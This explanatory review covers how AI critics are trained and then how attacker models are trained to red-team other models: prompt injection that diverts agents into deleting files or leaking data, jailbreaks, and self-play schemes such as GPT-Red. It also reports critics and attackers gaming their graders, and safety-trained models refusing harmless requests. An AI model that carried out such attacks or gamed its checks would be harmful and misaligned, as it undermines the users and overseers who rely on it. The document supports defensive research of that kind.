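A test limited to bugs that people have already caught can't show whether a critic finds the ones they miss. McAleese and colleagues therefore had the version of CriticGPT without FSBS criticise a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code, so the critic was working outside the subject it had trained on.

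When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the reported problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. For comparison, a second contractor re-rating "flawless" answers without critiques gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The two percentages describe different groups of answers, so they do not show that critiques made people four times better at finding faults. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Suppose that a second contractor would mark down 6 of every 100 "flawless" answers without any help, and that the critic flags 25 of the 100, including those 6. Contractors would then confirm a problem in 24% of the flagged answers, even if the critiques had no effect on their judgement. The critic would still be useful, because it would have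 reduced the number of answers to check from 100 to 25.

Reading a critique may also have persuaded some contractors to mark down an answer that deserved its original rating. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing a problem that the model had invented. In the other 76% of flagged cases, contractors did not confirm a problem of that severity. The researchers could raise the chance of finding a real problem and lower the rate of invented ones by sending people the critiques that the reward model scored most highly.

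### People working with the critic

OpenAI intended CriticGPT to assist human raters, so McAleese and colleagues also tested raters working with CriticGPT. They gave contractors a review form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractors could keep, delete, edit or add to. Contractors often kept or deleted comments, and less often edited them or added new ones.

People working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided people. The contractors who deleted CriticGPT's comments were evidently removing some of the false alarms.

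Whether the team was better than CriticGPT alone depends on the measure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people and models checking facts together, describes the CriticGPT result as a failure to make the team outperform the AI. That is accurate for finding bugs, since the team and CriticGPT caught similar numbers. Raters also preferred the team's critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT's. But McAleese and colleagues were also interested in the trade-off between comprehensive and spurious criticism. For equally comprehensive critiques, the team made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did at any setting of FSBS.

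The later study suggests that how the critic's work is presented may limit what a team can achieve. Jain and colleagues had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an individual person, but people did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it had low confidence. The researchers gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output for those 280 sentences.

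When people saw the fact-checker's reasoning along with its verdicts, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked better. People's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others. The researchers then used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high, and otherwise the majority verdict of people who had seen the evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the fact-checker or people alone.

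Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than they were with no help.

A form pre-filled with CriticGPT's objections resembles the displays that led people to rely too much on the fact-checker, because the person starts from the model's conclusions. The result may not apply to code review, which is a different task from checking facts, but it is a reason to test other designs, such as showing reviewers an input on which the program fails and letting them decide what is wrong.

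### Limits of the evidence

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that planted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes that language models make by themselves, and suggested training models to insert more realistic bugs. Later work on training models to fix bugs supports their concern. In *BugPilot* (2025), coding agents tried to add features to a program and sometimes broke it by accident. These accidental bugs were more efficient training data than deliberately inserted ones. The experiment did not involve critics, but planted bugs could also be less effective for training a critic. One sign that this happened with CriticGPT is that it tended to miss error types that contractors rarely planted.

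The tampered answers were also short, averaging about 400 tokens, and CriticGPT could not look through a larger project for related files. The researchers concentrated on errors that a critic can point to in one place, but a real bug may come from several distant parts of a program that don't work together. Trębacz and colleagues later wrote that CriticGPT had shaped OpenAI's methods but was unsuitable for practical use.

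McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped people judge solutions to harder problems, taken from programming contests. Contractors saw pairs of solutions, one that had passed the official tests and one that had failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running the code. Seeing a model's critique of each solution did not significantly improve their accuracy. The critic was an early one without FSBS, and the researchers thought it may have been at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to get a correct one for each hard problem but only one critique of each solution. Still, this was the most direct test of whether critiques helped people judge code correctly, since the official tests had already established which solution was correct.

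OpenAI wanted critics to improve contractors' ratings so that RLHF would produce a better assistant, but it did not test whether this happened, which is the largest gap in the work. A test would have meant training one assistant on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then comparing the code they wrote. That was too expensive, so McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant. They noted that this assumption could fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If many raters make the same mistake because they have read similar critiques, the assistant may learn it.

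The method also needed a lot of skilled human work. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) says this kind of training is limited by the high cost and uncertain quality of human annotation, and proposes rewarding a critic for how much its critiques improve the revised answer.

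## How can a critic be trained without people rating its criticism?

To avoid the cost of human rankings, researchers have looked for rewards that a computer can calculate. If a critic reviews a program, another model can rewrite the program using the critique, and a computer can then run tests on the new version. If a critic judges an answer to a maths problem, software can compare its verdict with the answer key. If a critic claims that a proof contains a gap, a second model can check whether the gap exists. A critic can exploit each of these rewards in a different way.

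### Rewarding the repaired program

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called CTRL to train a critic of computer code. One model, the generator, writes a program. The critic then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the generator revises its program using the critique. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests, and 0 if it doesn't. The generator stays fixed during training, so the critic can raise its reward only by writing critiques that help that generator.

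Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available coding model. Few of the critiques it could write would lead to a passing program, which makes learning from reward alone difficult. Xie and colleagues therefore first showed the critic the test results while it wrote critiques, then trained it to write similar critiques without seeing the results.

Reinforcement learning followed, on 18,820 programming problems. The critic wrote several critiques of the same program, the generator made a revision from each, and the training algorithm compared each critique with the group:

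advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one critique in a group of four leads to a passing program, its advantage is about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6, so training makes critiques like the successful one more likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, that program provides no training signal.

On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the generator solved 7.9% of problems on its first attempt. One round of critique and revision raised this to 8.4% with the untrained critic, 10.7% with GPT-4o as the critic, and 11.8% with the trained critic. Five rounds with the trained critic raised it to 16.2%. The untrained critic also reached 11.8% in one round when it could see the test results, which the trained critic did not see.

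Reinforcement learning helped mostly by reducing how often the critic's feedback led the generator to break correct programs. Before this training, revisions fixed 3.5% of all programs but broke 3.0%. Only 7.9% were correct to begin with, so the revisions broke more than a third of the correct programs. After reinforcement learning, revisions fixed 4.7% of all programs and broke 0.9%.

The trained critic sometimes helped a stronger model. With GPT-4o as the generator, one round of critique raised the CodeContests result from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, GPT-4o did slightly better with its own critiques or the untrained Qwen model's than with the trained critic's.

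This reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. A critic can raise a false objection and still earn full reward if the generator responds by writing a better program. It could also solve the problem itself and put the solution in the critique. The reward also doesn't cover qualities that the tests measure poorly. On LiveCodeBench, more programs passed overall after revision with the trained critic, but the share that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

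### Too cautious or too aggressive

A critic has to judge whether an answer is right and, if it isn't, give advice that helps to fix it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding only the revised answer can improve the advice while leaving the judgement poor. They trained critics for an "actor", the model that answers a question and then revises its answer. In preliminary experiments on school maths problems, they tried three rewards:

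- **r_refine** is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **r_Δ** is the correctness of the revised answer minus the correctness of the original, so it can be 1, 0 or −1.
- **r_correction** is 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. The actor spoiled fewer right answers, but the critic did little to help it correct wrong ones. It makes sense that these rewards had similar effects, because the original answer is already fixed when the critic starts writing. Subtracting that answer's correctness changes the size of the reward but not which critique scores highest.

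With r_correction, the critic learned to encourage changes too aggressively, because the reward for a correction was five times the reward for leaving a right answer intact. The actor corrected more of its mistakes but continued to turn right answers into wrong ones. Under all three rewards, the critic became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

### Verdicts first, then advice

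Critique-RL trains the verdict before the advice. In the first stage, the actor's revision plays no part in the reward. The critic earns r_dis, which is 1 if its verdict on the original answer agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average of

r_dis − β × KL(starting critic, current critic)

The KL term measures how far the critic's outputs have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Before this training began, the critic had already been trained on 6,000 example critiques written by a model.

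The second stage adds the reward for a right answer after revision, but keeps the reward for a correct verdict:

r_refine + β₁ × r_dis − β₂ × KL(first-stage critic, current critic)

Both added terms help preserve what the critic learned in the first stage. A critic that gives useful advice but starts approving wrong answers loses part of its reward. The paper gives the weight β₁ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so its actual value is uncertain.

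Xi and colleagues compared the method with four others, using small Qwen2.5 models as both actor and critic. One baseline only imitated example critiques. Another, STaR, repeatedly trained on its own critiques that had led to right answers. Retroformer and CTRL used reinforcement learning with rewards based on revision. The table gives results for the models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on three sets of maths problems:

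| Critic | MATH: right after revision | GSM8K: right after revision | AQuA: right after revision | MATH: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| STaR | 54.1% | 80.5% | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| Retroformer | 52.3% | 80.8% | 63.4% | 68.0% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

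Critique-RL did best on all of them, though its lead on AQuA was small. Its advantage was larger in verdicts than in final answers. On the MATH problems, a smaller version of the actor was right 48.6% of the time after revision. Removing the first training stage reduced this to 47.6%, and removing the verdict reward and its KL penalty from the second stage reduced it to 47.3%. These differences are modest, so the critic's better judgement is a stronger reason to train verdicts separately than the actor's final score.

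Critique-RL checks the critic's overall verdict but not the particular fault it reports. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it assess 600 critiques, and it rated 93.3% of them high quality. But they had chosen only critiques that helped the actor turn a wrong answer into a right one, so this figure doesn't show how often the critic's objections are sound in general.

### Checking whether the reported fault exists

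A mathematical proof needs closer checking than a final number, because bad reasoning can lead to a correct conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for proofs. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

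To start the training, mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs written by a model. The verifier then earned

R_format × R_score

where R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_score is 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the expert's, so a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

This reward left a loophole. Suppose a proof has a gap in its third step and deserves a 0. The verifier could give it a 0 because of an imaginary error in the first step, and still earn full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Its own rating of the analysis became another factor in the reward:

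R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

In the example, R_meta is 0 because the only reported error is imaginary, so the whole reward is 0. An analysis that mixes real and imaginary faults gets an R_meta of 0.5.

With this addition, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's feedback, so experts might see a smaller improvement.

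The meta-verifier catches false alarms but not missed faults. Its instructions tell it to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof is obviously wrong. Only R_score penalises the verifier for approving a bad proof, so training still depends on a reliable score for each proof.

People supplied those scores at first. Experts also rated the verifier's analyses to provide training data for the meta-verifier, so the method began with the kind of human rating that it later replaced. In the last two rounds of training, a fully automatic process scored the new proofs:

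1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the majority decides whether the fault is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a valid fault, it gets a 1. The process sets aside the remaining proofs.

Shao and colleagues report that these scores agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. But if every analysis misses the same fault, the proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to approve it. Such shared misses are more likely when one model writes all the analyses.

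The verifier then supplied rewards for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and its reward was

R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is again R_score × R_meta. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Before this training, the model tended to claim its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find faults in them.

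The final model could both write and check proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's own grading. The process took a lot of computation, since for each problem the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

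### A critic that rejects everything

To see how these rewards apply to a bad critic, suppose an actor answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. One critic calls every answer wrong and invents a fault in each. The actor then corrects 10 of its 40 wrong answers but spoils 12 of its 60 right ones, which leaves 58 right. Another critic approves every answer, so the actor changes nothing.

A careful critic rejects 32 of the 40 wrong answers and 6 of the 60 right ones. The actor corrects 16 of the wrong answers and spoils 2 of the right ones, which leaves 74 right. The careful critic reports a real fault in 28 of the 32 wrong answers it rejects. The table shows the average reward per answer, ignoring KL penalties and assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

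| Reward | Rejects everything | Approves everything | Careful critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer after revision (CTRL, r_refine) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Change in correctness (r_Δ) | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Extra reward for corrections (r_correction) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Correct verdict (Critique-RL, first stage) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Revision plus verdict (second stage, β₁ = 0.2) | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
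| Correct score and real faults (DeepSeekMath-V2) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

A careful critic scores highest under every reward, but a critic in training may not have learned to be careful yet. Of the two lazy strategies, approving everything scores only slightly higher than rejecting everything under r_refine and r_Δ. Under r_correction, rejecting everything scores higher, even though it makes the final answers worse. The verdict reward penalises constant rejection more heavily.

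That penalty disappears if most of the answers are wrong. Suppose the actor gets only 20 of the 100 right and all other rates stay the same. The critic that rejects everything is now correct 80% of the time, close to the careful critic's 82%. It also raises the number of right answers from 20 to 36, so it earns a higher revision reward than a critic that approves everything. DeepSeek's reward still gives it 0, because none of the faults it reports are real.

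The share of right answers also affects how to read published results. In one test, Xi and colleagues paired their 7-billion-parameter critics with a much larger actor, which got 21.4% of a set of university-level problems right. The three rival critics judged its answers correctly 21–23% of the time, about what a critic would score by approving every answer. Critique-RL's critic was correct 46.6% of the time, a large improvement, but a critic that rejected every answer would have scored about 79%.

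### Work with no tests or answer key

All of these rewards need some standard of correctness. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that success in an essay or a research report is ambiguous, has several dimensions and does not reduce to one fixed criterion. Developers can still use the same training methods if another model supplies the standard, but the critic then learns that model's preferences.

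Xi and colleagues tried this with summaries of news articles. A reward model scored each summary before and after revision, and these scores replaced the answer key. Training reduced the critic's average error in predicting the scores from 2.77 to 0.98 points on a ten-point scale, and the revised summaries scored slightly higher. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so the experiment does not show whether people would prefer the new summaries.

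A more recent method tries to establish whether the critique caused the improvement. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained critics for creative writing and long research reports. A capable actor, the model that revises the text, may improve it while ignoring the critique, and a good critique may fail because the actor can't carry it out. Their method, TAISCORE, therefore gives a judge model the task, the original text, the critique and the revision together. The judge's score, from 1 to 10, is based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. This score is the critic's reward.

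Kim and colleagues tested how much a critique's content mattered by giving the same actor different kinds of feedback on the same writing. The original texts scored 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing test marked by a model.

| Feedback given to the actor | Change in score after revision |
|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A TAISCORE critique of a different text | +0.55 |
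| Critique from a much larger, untrained critic | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded only for how good its critique looked | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded only for a better revision | +2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAISCORE | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement with the TAISCORE critic would have happened without any critique, so a reward based only on the revised text partly credits the critic for the actor's work. Performance dropped when the actor received a critique of a different text, which shows that the critique's specific content also matters.

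Kim and colleagues then trained the actor to prefer its revised texts to its original ones, and alternated between training the critic and the actor for three rounds. The score of the actor's first drafts rose from 72.33 to 76.72. It reached 75.96 when the critic and the actor were trained only once each, and 75.41 with the larger, untrained critic. Three students compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which system had written them. A majority preferred the text from the actor trained with the TAISCORE critic on 35 prompts, and the text from the actor trained with the larger critic on 7.

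This is better evidence than a model's scores alone, but the sample is small, and the students judged the finished texts rather than whether the criticisms were true. Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, repeat some of the judge's work. It chose the same best critique and revision as the judge for 89.5% of 200 prompts, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one judge's quirks.

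Some open-ended work can eventually be tested. Researchers can try out an idea for improving a machine-learning system, for example, though the experiment may be expensive. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains critics to pick out promising ideas, then investigates using their predictions as a reward for the model that proposes the ideas. Experiments can show when such a critic's predictions are wrong, but there is no equivalent test for an essay.

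### Critics that anyone can download

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 openly, so other developers can run its proof checker. One of the best-documented public critics for general requests comes from the chip company NVIDIA and learned from people. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators to write feedback on answers from a range of models and to edit some of the answers. The answers covered subjects including general questions, science, code and writing in other languages.

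Three to five annotators reviewed each answer, each writing two to ten sentences on how helpful it was and why. The researchers kept the three reviews that agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken. The data contained feedback on 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461.

NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama 3.3 to imitate the human comments, producing a feedback model called Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Feedback. The model acts as a critic, but NVIDIA did not train it with a reward for exposing errors. NVIDIA also released an edit model, which revises an answer using the feedback. An early version often copied the original answer, probably because the human editors had left most of the text unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore added examples that marked an unchanged copy as worse than a good edit.

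In March 2025, a system that combined these methods scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, compared with 92.3 for DeepSeek's R1 model. The score measures how helpful the final answers were, not how many of the reported faults were real. NVIDIA's licence allows commercial use of both models, so a developer can add them to a product without collecting ratings.

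## How are models trained to attack other models?

Developers look for weaknesses in their own models by attacking them, which they call red teaming. People still do much of this work, but OpenAI says that human testers can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. An attacker model can write thousands of attacks. The main problem is that an attacker rewarded for causing failures tends to find one attack that works and repeat it.

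### Rewarding offensive replies

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker model at DeepMind to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Both ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker wrote a question, the chatbot answered, and a smaller classifier model estimated the probability that the answer was offensive.

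Before any training, the attacking model wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt, and 3.7% of them, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when a classifier rated the reply as more likely to be offensive. The most effective attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it kept producing variations of one hypothetical question.

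This loss of variety occurs because each question is rewarded separately, so the thousandth version of a successful question earns as much as the first. Suppose one type of question succeeds 40% of the time and fifty others each succeed 10% of the time. The attacker earns the most by always asking the 40% type, although a developer would learn more from the other fifty.

Perez and colleagues tried to limit the problem with a KL penalty, which discouraged the attacker from moving too far from the model it started as. Training minimised

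α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

where the loss falls as the reward rises. The 40% success rate came with α at 0.3. With α at 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as varied as those of paid human testers, and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. People and models still seemed to find different failures. The human testers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the attackers.

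Another way to keep attacks varied is to reward variety directly. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) added a term to the reward for differences among the prompts in each batch. Without this term, the attacker produced only a very narrow set of prompts, whether it was trained to draw out toxic text or falsehoods.

### Rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step method. First, an ordinary language model wrote a long list of goals for the attacker, each with a yes-or-no question for checking success. For example, if the goal was to make the target recommend daily exercise, the question was whether the reply did so. The attacker then learned to achieve these goals, and a grading model's answers to the questions supplied the reward.

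Varied goals did not fully solve the problem, because the attacker could use the same trick for all of them. The researchers therefore had it make several attempts at each goal, and rewarded every attempt after the first for differing from the earlier ones. To compare the attacks' style rather than their subject, they converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then removed the part that the goals accounted for. A later attempt earned

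success × difference from the most similar earlier attempt × length factor

The length factor penalised long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise seem original by adding irrelevant text.

Multiplying the terms keeps the attacker from earning a high reward by doing well on only one of them. Suppose a near-copy of an earlier attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference, while a new approach scores 0.5 and 0.6. If both have a length factor of 1, the near-copy earns 0.09 and the new approach earns 0.30. Adding the success and difference scores would give them almost equal totals, 1.0 and 1.1.

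Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, using smaller models as attackers. In one experiment, the attackers tried to jailbreak the target, which means getting it to write content it should refuse to write. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation system, which flags unsafe text, to judge whether each attack had succeeded. In the table, a diversity score near zero means the attacks were almost identical.

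| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success, with a length penalty | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also penalised for resembling earlier batches ("curiosity") | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt each | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

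The full method's attacks succeeded somewhat less often but were much more varied. Results differed widely between training runs, especially for the curiosity method, whose success rate had a margin of 42 percentage points. That method's attacks also looked fairly uniform to a human reader, although they scored higher on diversity than those of the attacker rewarded for success.

The attackers also often did not follow their assigned goals. For jailbreaks, the success score averaged the yes-or-no check with the moderation system's score, and the attackers mostly learned to raise the moderation score. Attackers that made one attempt achieved their specific goals 15% of the time, and those that made several attempts did so only 3% of the time.

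This did not happen with prompt injection, where the yes-or-no question was the only measure of success. A moderation system can't serve as a general test for prompt injection, because a reply that is right for one user may be wrong for another. Attackers trained with the full method succeeded in 35% of these attempts, and the untrained attacker in 2%.

In both experiments, automated graders supplied the reward and helped measure the results. An attacker could therefore succeed by exploiting a weakness in the grader rather than in the target. Beutel and colleagues called this an open problem.

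### One model in both roles

A fixed target also encourages the attacker to repeat itself, because an attack that works once will keep working. If the target learns from each attack, the attacker has to find new ones.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model as both attacker and defender. This is a form of self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other or with themselves. The model rewrites a simple request, which may be harmful or harmless, as the attacker, then answers the new version as the defender. Its reasoning in each role is hidden from the other.

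A separate judge model decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses points for the harmfulness of its answer, and again for whether it refused appropriately. If each part is worth one point, the defender earns:

- 2 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one safely
- 0 for refusing a harmless request
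- −2 for giving harmful help with a harmful request

The attacker's score in this game is the defender's score with the sign reversed. The attacker also gains points if its version of a harmful request is still harmful, or its version of a harmless request is still harmless, and loses points otherwise. In either role, the model also earns a small bonus for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

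Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for training both sides together. In a simplified version of the game, a judge scores each answer from −1 to 1, with negative scores for unsafe answers and 0 for a refusal. The defender is rewarded for high scores and the attacker for low ones. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Since the defender could refuse everything and score 0, its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt led to a lower score than that average, the attacker would switch to it. So at equilibrium, no prompt can lead to a score below 0.

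This guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and it applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult.

The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. They tested the models on WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes disguised harmful requests. The starting model gave a harmful reply to 99.1% of these, and Meta's official version to 67.5%. Training the starting model on a fixed set of attacks reduced its figure to 43.2%, and Self-RedTeam reduced it to 24.0%. The researchers also trained both of these versions on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of their answers.

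Joint training also produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The latter's attacks became less varied as training went on. That attacker also learned to change whether a request was harmful, and by the end only about half of its rewrites matched the originals in this respect.

The safer model was less useful in some ways. It answered 80.6% of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking but harmless requests, compared with 99.2% before training. Its score on one instruction-following test fell from 73.8% to 59.2%, although its scores on knowledge tests barely changed. A version without private reasoning looked even safer, with harmful replies to only 6.2% of the disguised requests, but it answered just 47% of the harmless ones. A low attack success rate can therefore come partly from refusing too many harmless requests.

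Another side effect of sharing one set of parameters between the roles was that the attacker sometimes refused to write an attack. Liu and colleagues saw this as a useful safety feature, but it is a drawback for a developer who mainly wants a strong attacker.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company described in July 2026, is a dedicated attacker trained against separate defenders. It started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. Most of the training concerned prompt injection, though some covered jailbreaks.

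The scenarios came largely from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its assistants, such as searching the web, managing email and writing code. OpenAI turned them into contests by letting the attacker change one part of what the defender reads. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training system chooses a task and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of one tool that the defender uses, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to delete files. The attacker also sees some of the context, often including the user's latest message.
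3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, revises them, and submits a final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts a valid attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The system calculates the rewards, checking whether the attacker achieved its goal and whether the defender finished its task.
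7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The trial runs in step 3 let the attacker learn from its failures. In a separate experiment, OpenAI found that an untrained attacker given the same number of attempts succeeded more often when it could revise its earlier attacks than when it wrote each one from scratch. The gap grew with the number of attempts.

The validity check stops the attacker from winning by unrealistic means. Without it, an attacker in training could gain reward by interfering with a search tool, even though a real criminal might control only part of a web page that the tool fetches. For jailbreaks, the system also rejects attempts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it, since the answer would give the user nothing substantially new.

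These checks don't remove every loophole. In some of OpenAI's training runs, attackers commonly exploited ambiguous instructions to make the automated grader count a reasonable reply as a violation. A successful attack may then show a flaw in the grader instead of the defender, as Beutel and colleagues had warned.

The defender earns its reward only if it also finishes its original task, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. A coding assistant that stopped work because a planted comment looked suspicious would defeat the attack but earn no reward.

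A long training run on attacks could have damaged GPT-Red's other abilities. OpenAI therefore mixed in ordinary reinforcement-learning tasks to preserve its honesty and its ability to follow instructions and work interactively in Codex. These qualities matter in an attacker too, because developers need it to pursue the goal they set and stay within the rules of the test.

### Why several defenders keep attacks varied

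OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, particularly ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to test each defender for weaknesses.

Suppose there are three defenders, each weak against a different kind of attack. Each kind works 80% of the time against the defender that is weak to it and 5% of the time against the other two. An attacker that always uses the same kind will succeed 30% of the time on average, while one that tests each defender and chooses accordingly will succeed 80% of the time. With only one defender, the attacker could reach 80% by always using the same kind of attack.

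To see whether GPT-Red adapted in this way, OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried attacks that had worked against one defender on the other eight. Some failed, so the attacker had learned to adjust its attacks to particular opponents. But OpenAI's evidence that the final GPT-Red produces varied attacks comes mainly from researchers reading them, so its variety is hard to compare with the scores that Beutel and colleagues reported.

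OpenAI also ran smaller experiments to test whether the defender needs to keep learning. When only the attacker trained, it became good at beating the defender it trained against, but it did worse against unfamiliar defenders and was more likely to repeat itself. In self-play, where both models train, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the falls were not simply due to the attacker forgetting old skills.

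OpenAI compared self-play, in which the attacker learns, with training against two attackers that did not learn, one of which could test and revise its attacks. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and finished with the best resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people tried to plant instructions that would divert AI agents. GPT-Red wrote new attacks to replace the human ones. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

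GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but part of its lead came from being able to test its attacks on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5, prompted to write an attack without testing it, did about as well as the people. It improved considerably when it could test and revise its attacks, but GPT-Red still did better. During training, GPT-Red had sometimes seen a full record of the defender's actions and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, which an outside attacker would not usually have.

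In another test, GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. The agent ran on a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers could use the lessons from one scenario in the next, and OpenAI ran each three times. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones. So on easy targets, training a specialized attacker may offer little advantage over prompting a capable general model.

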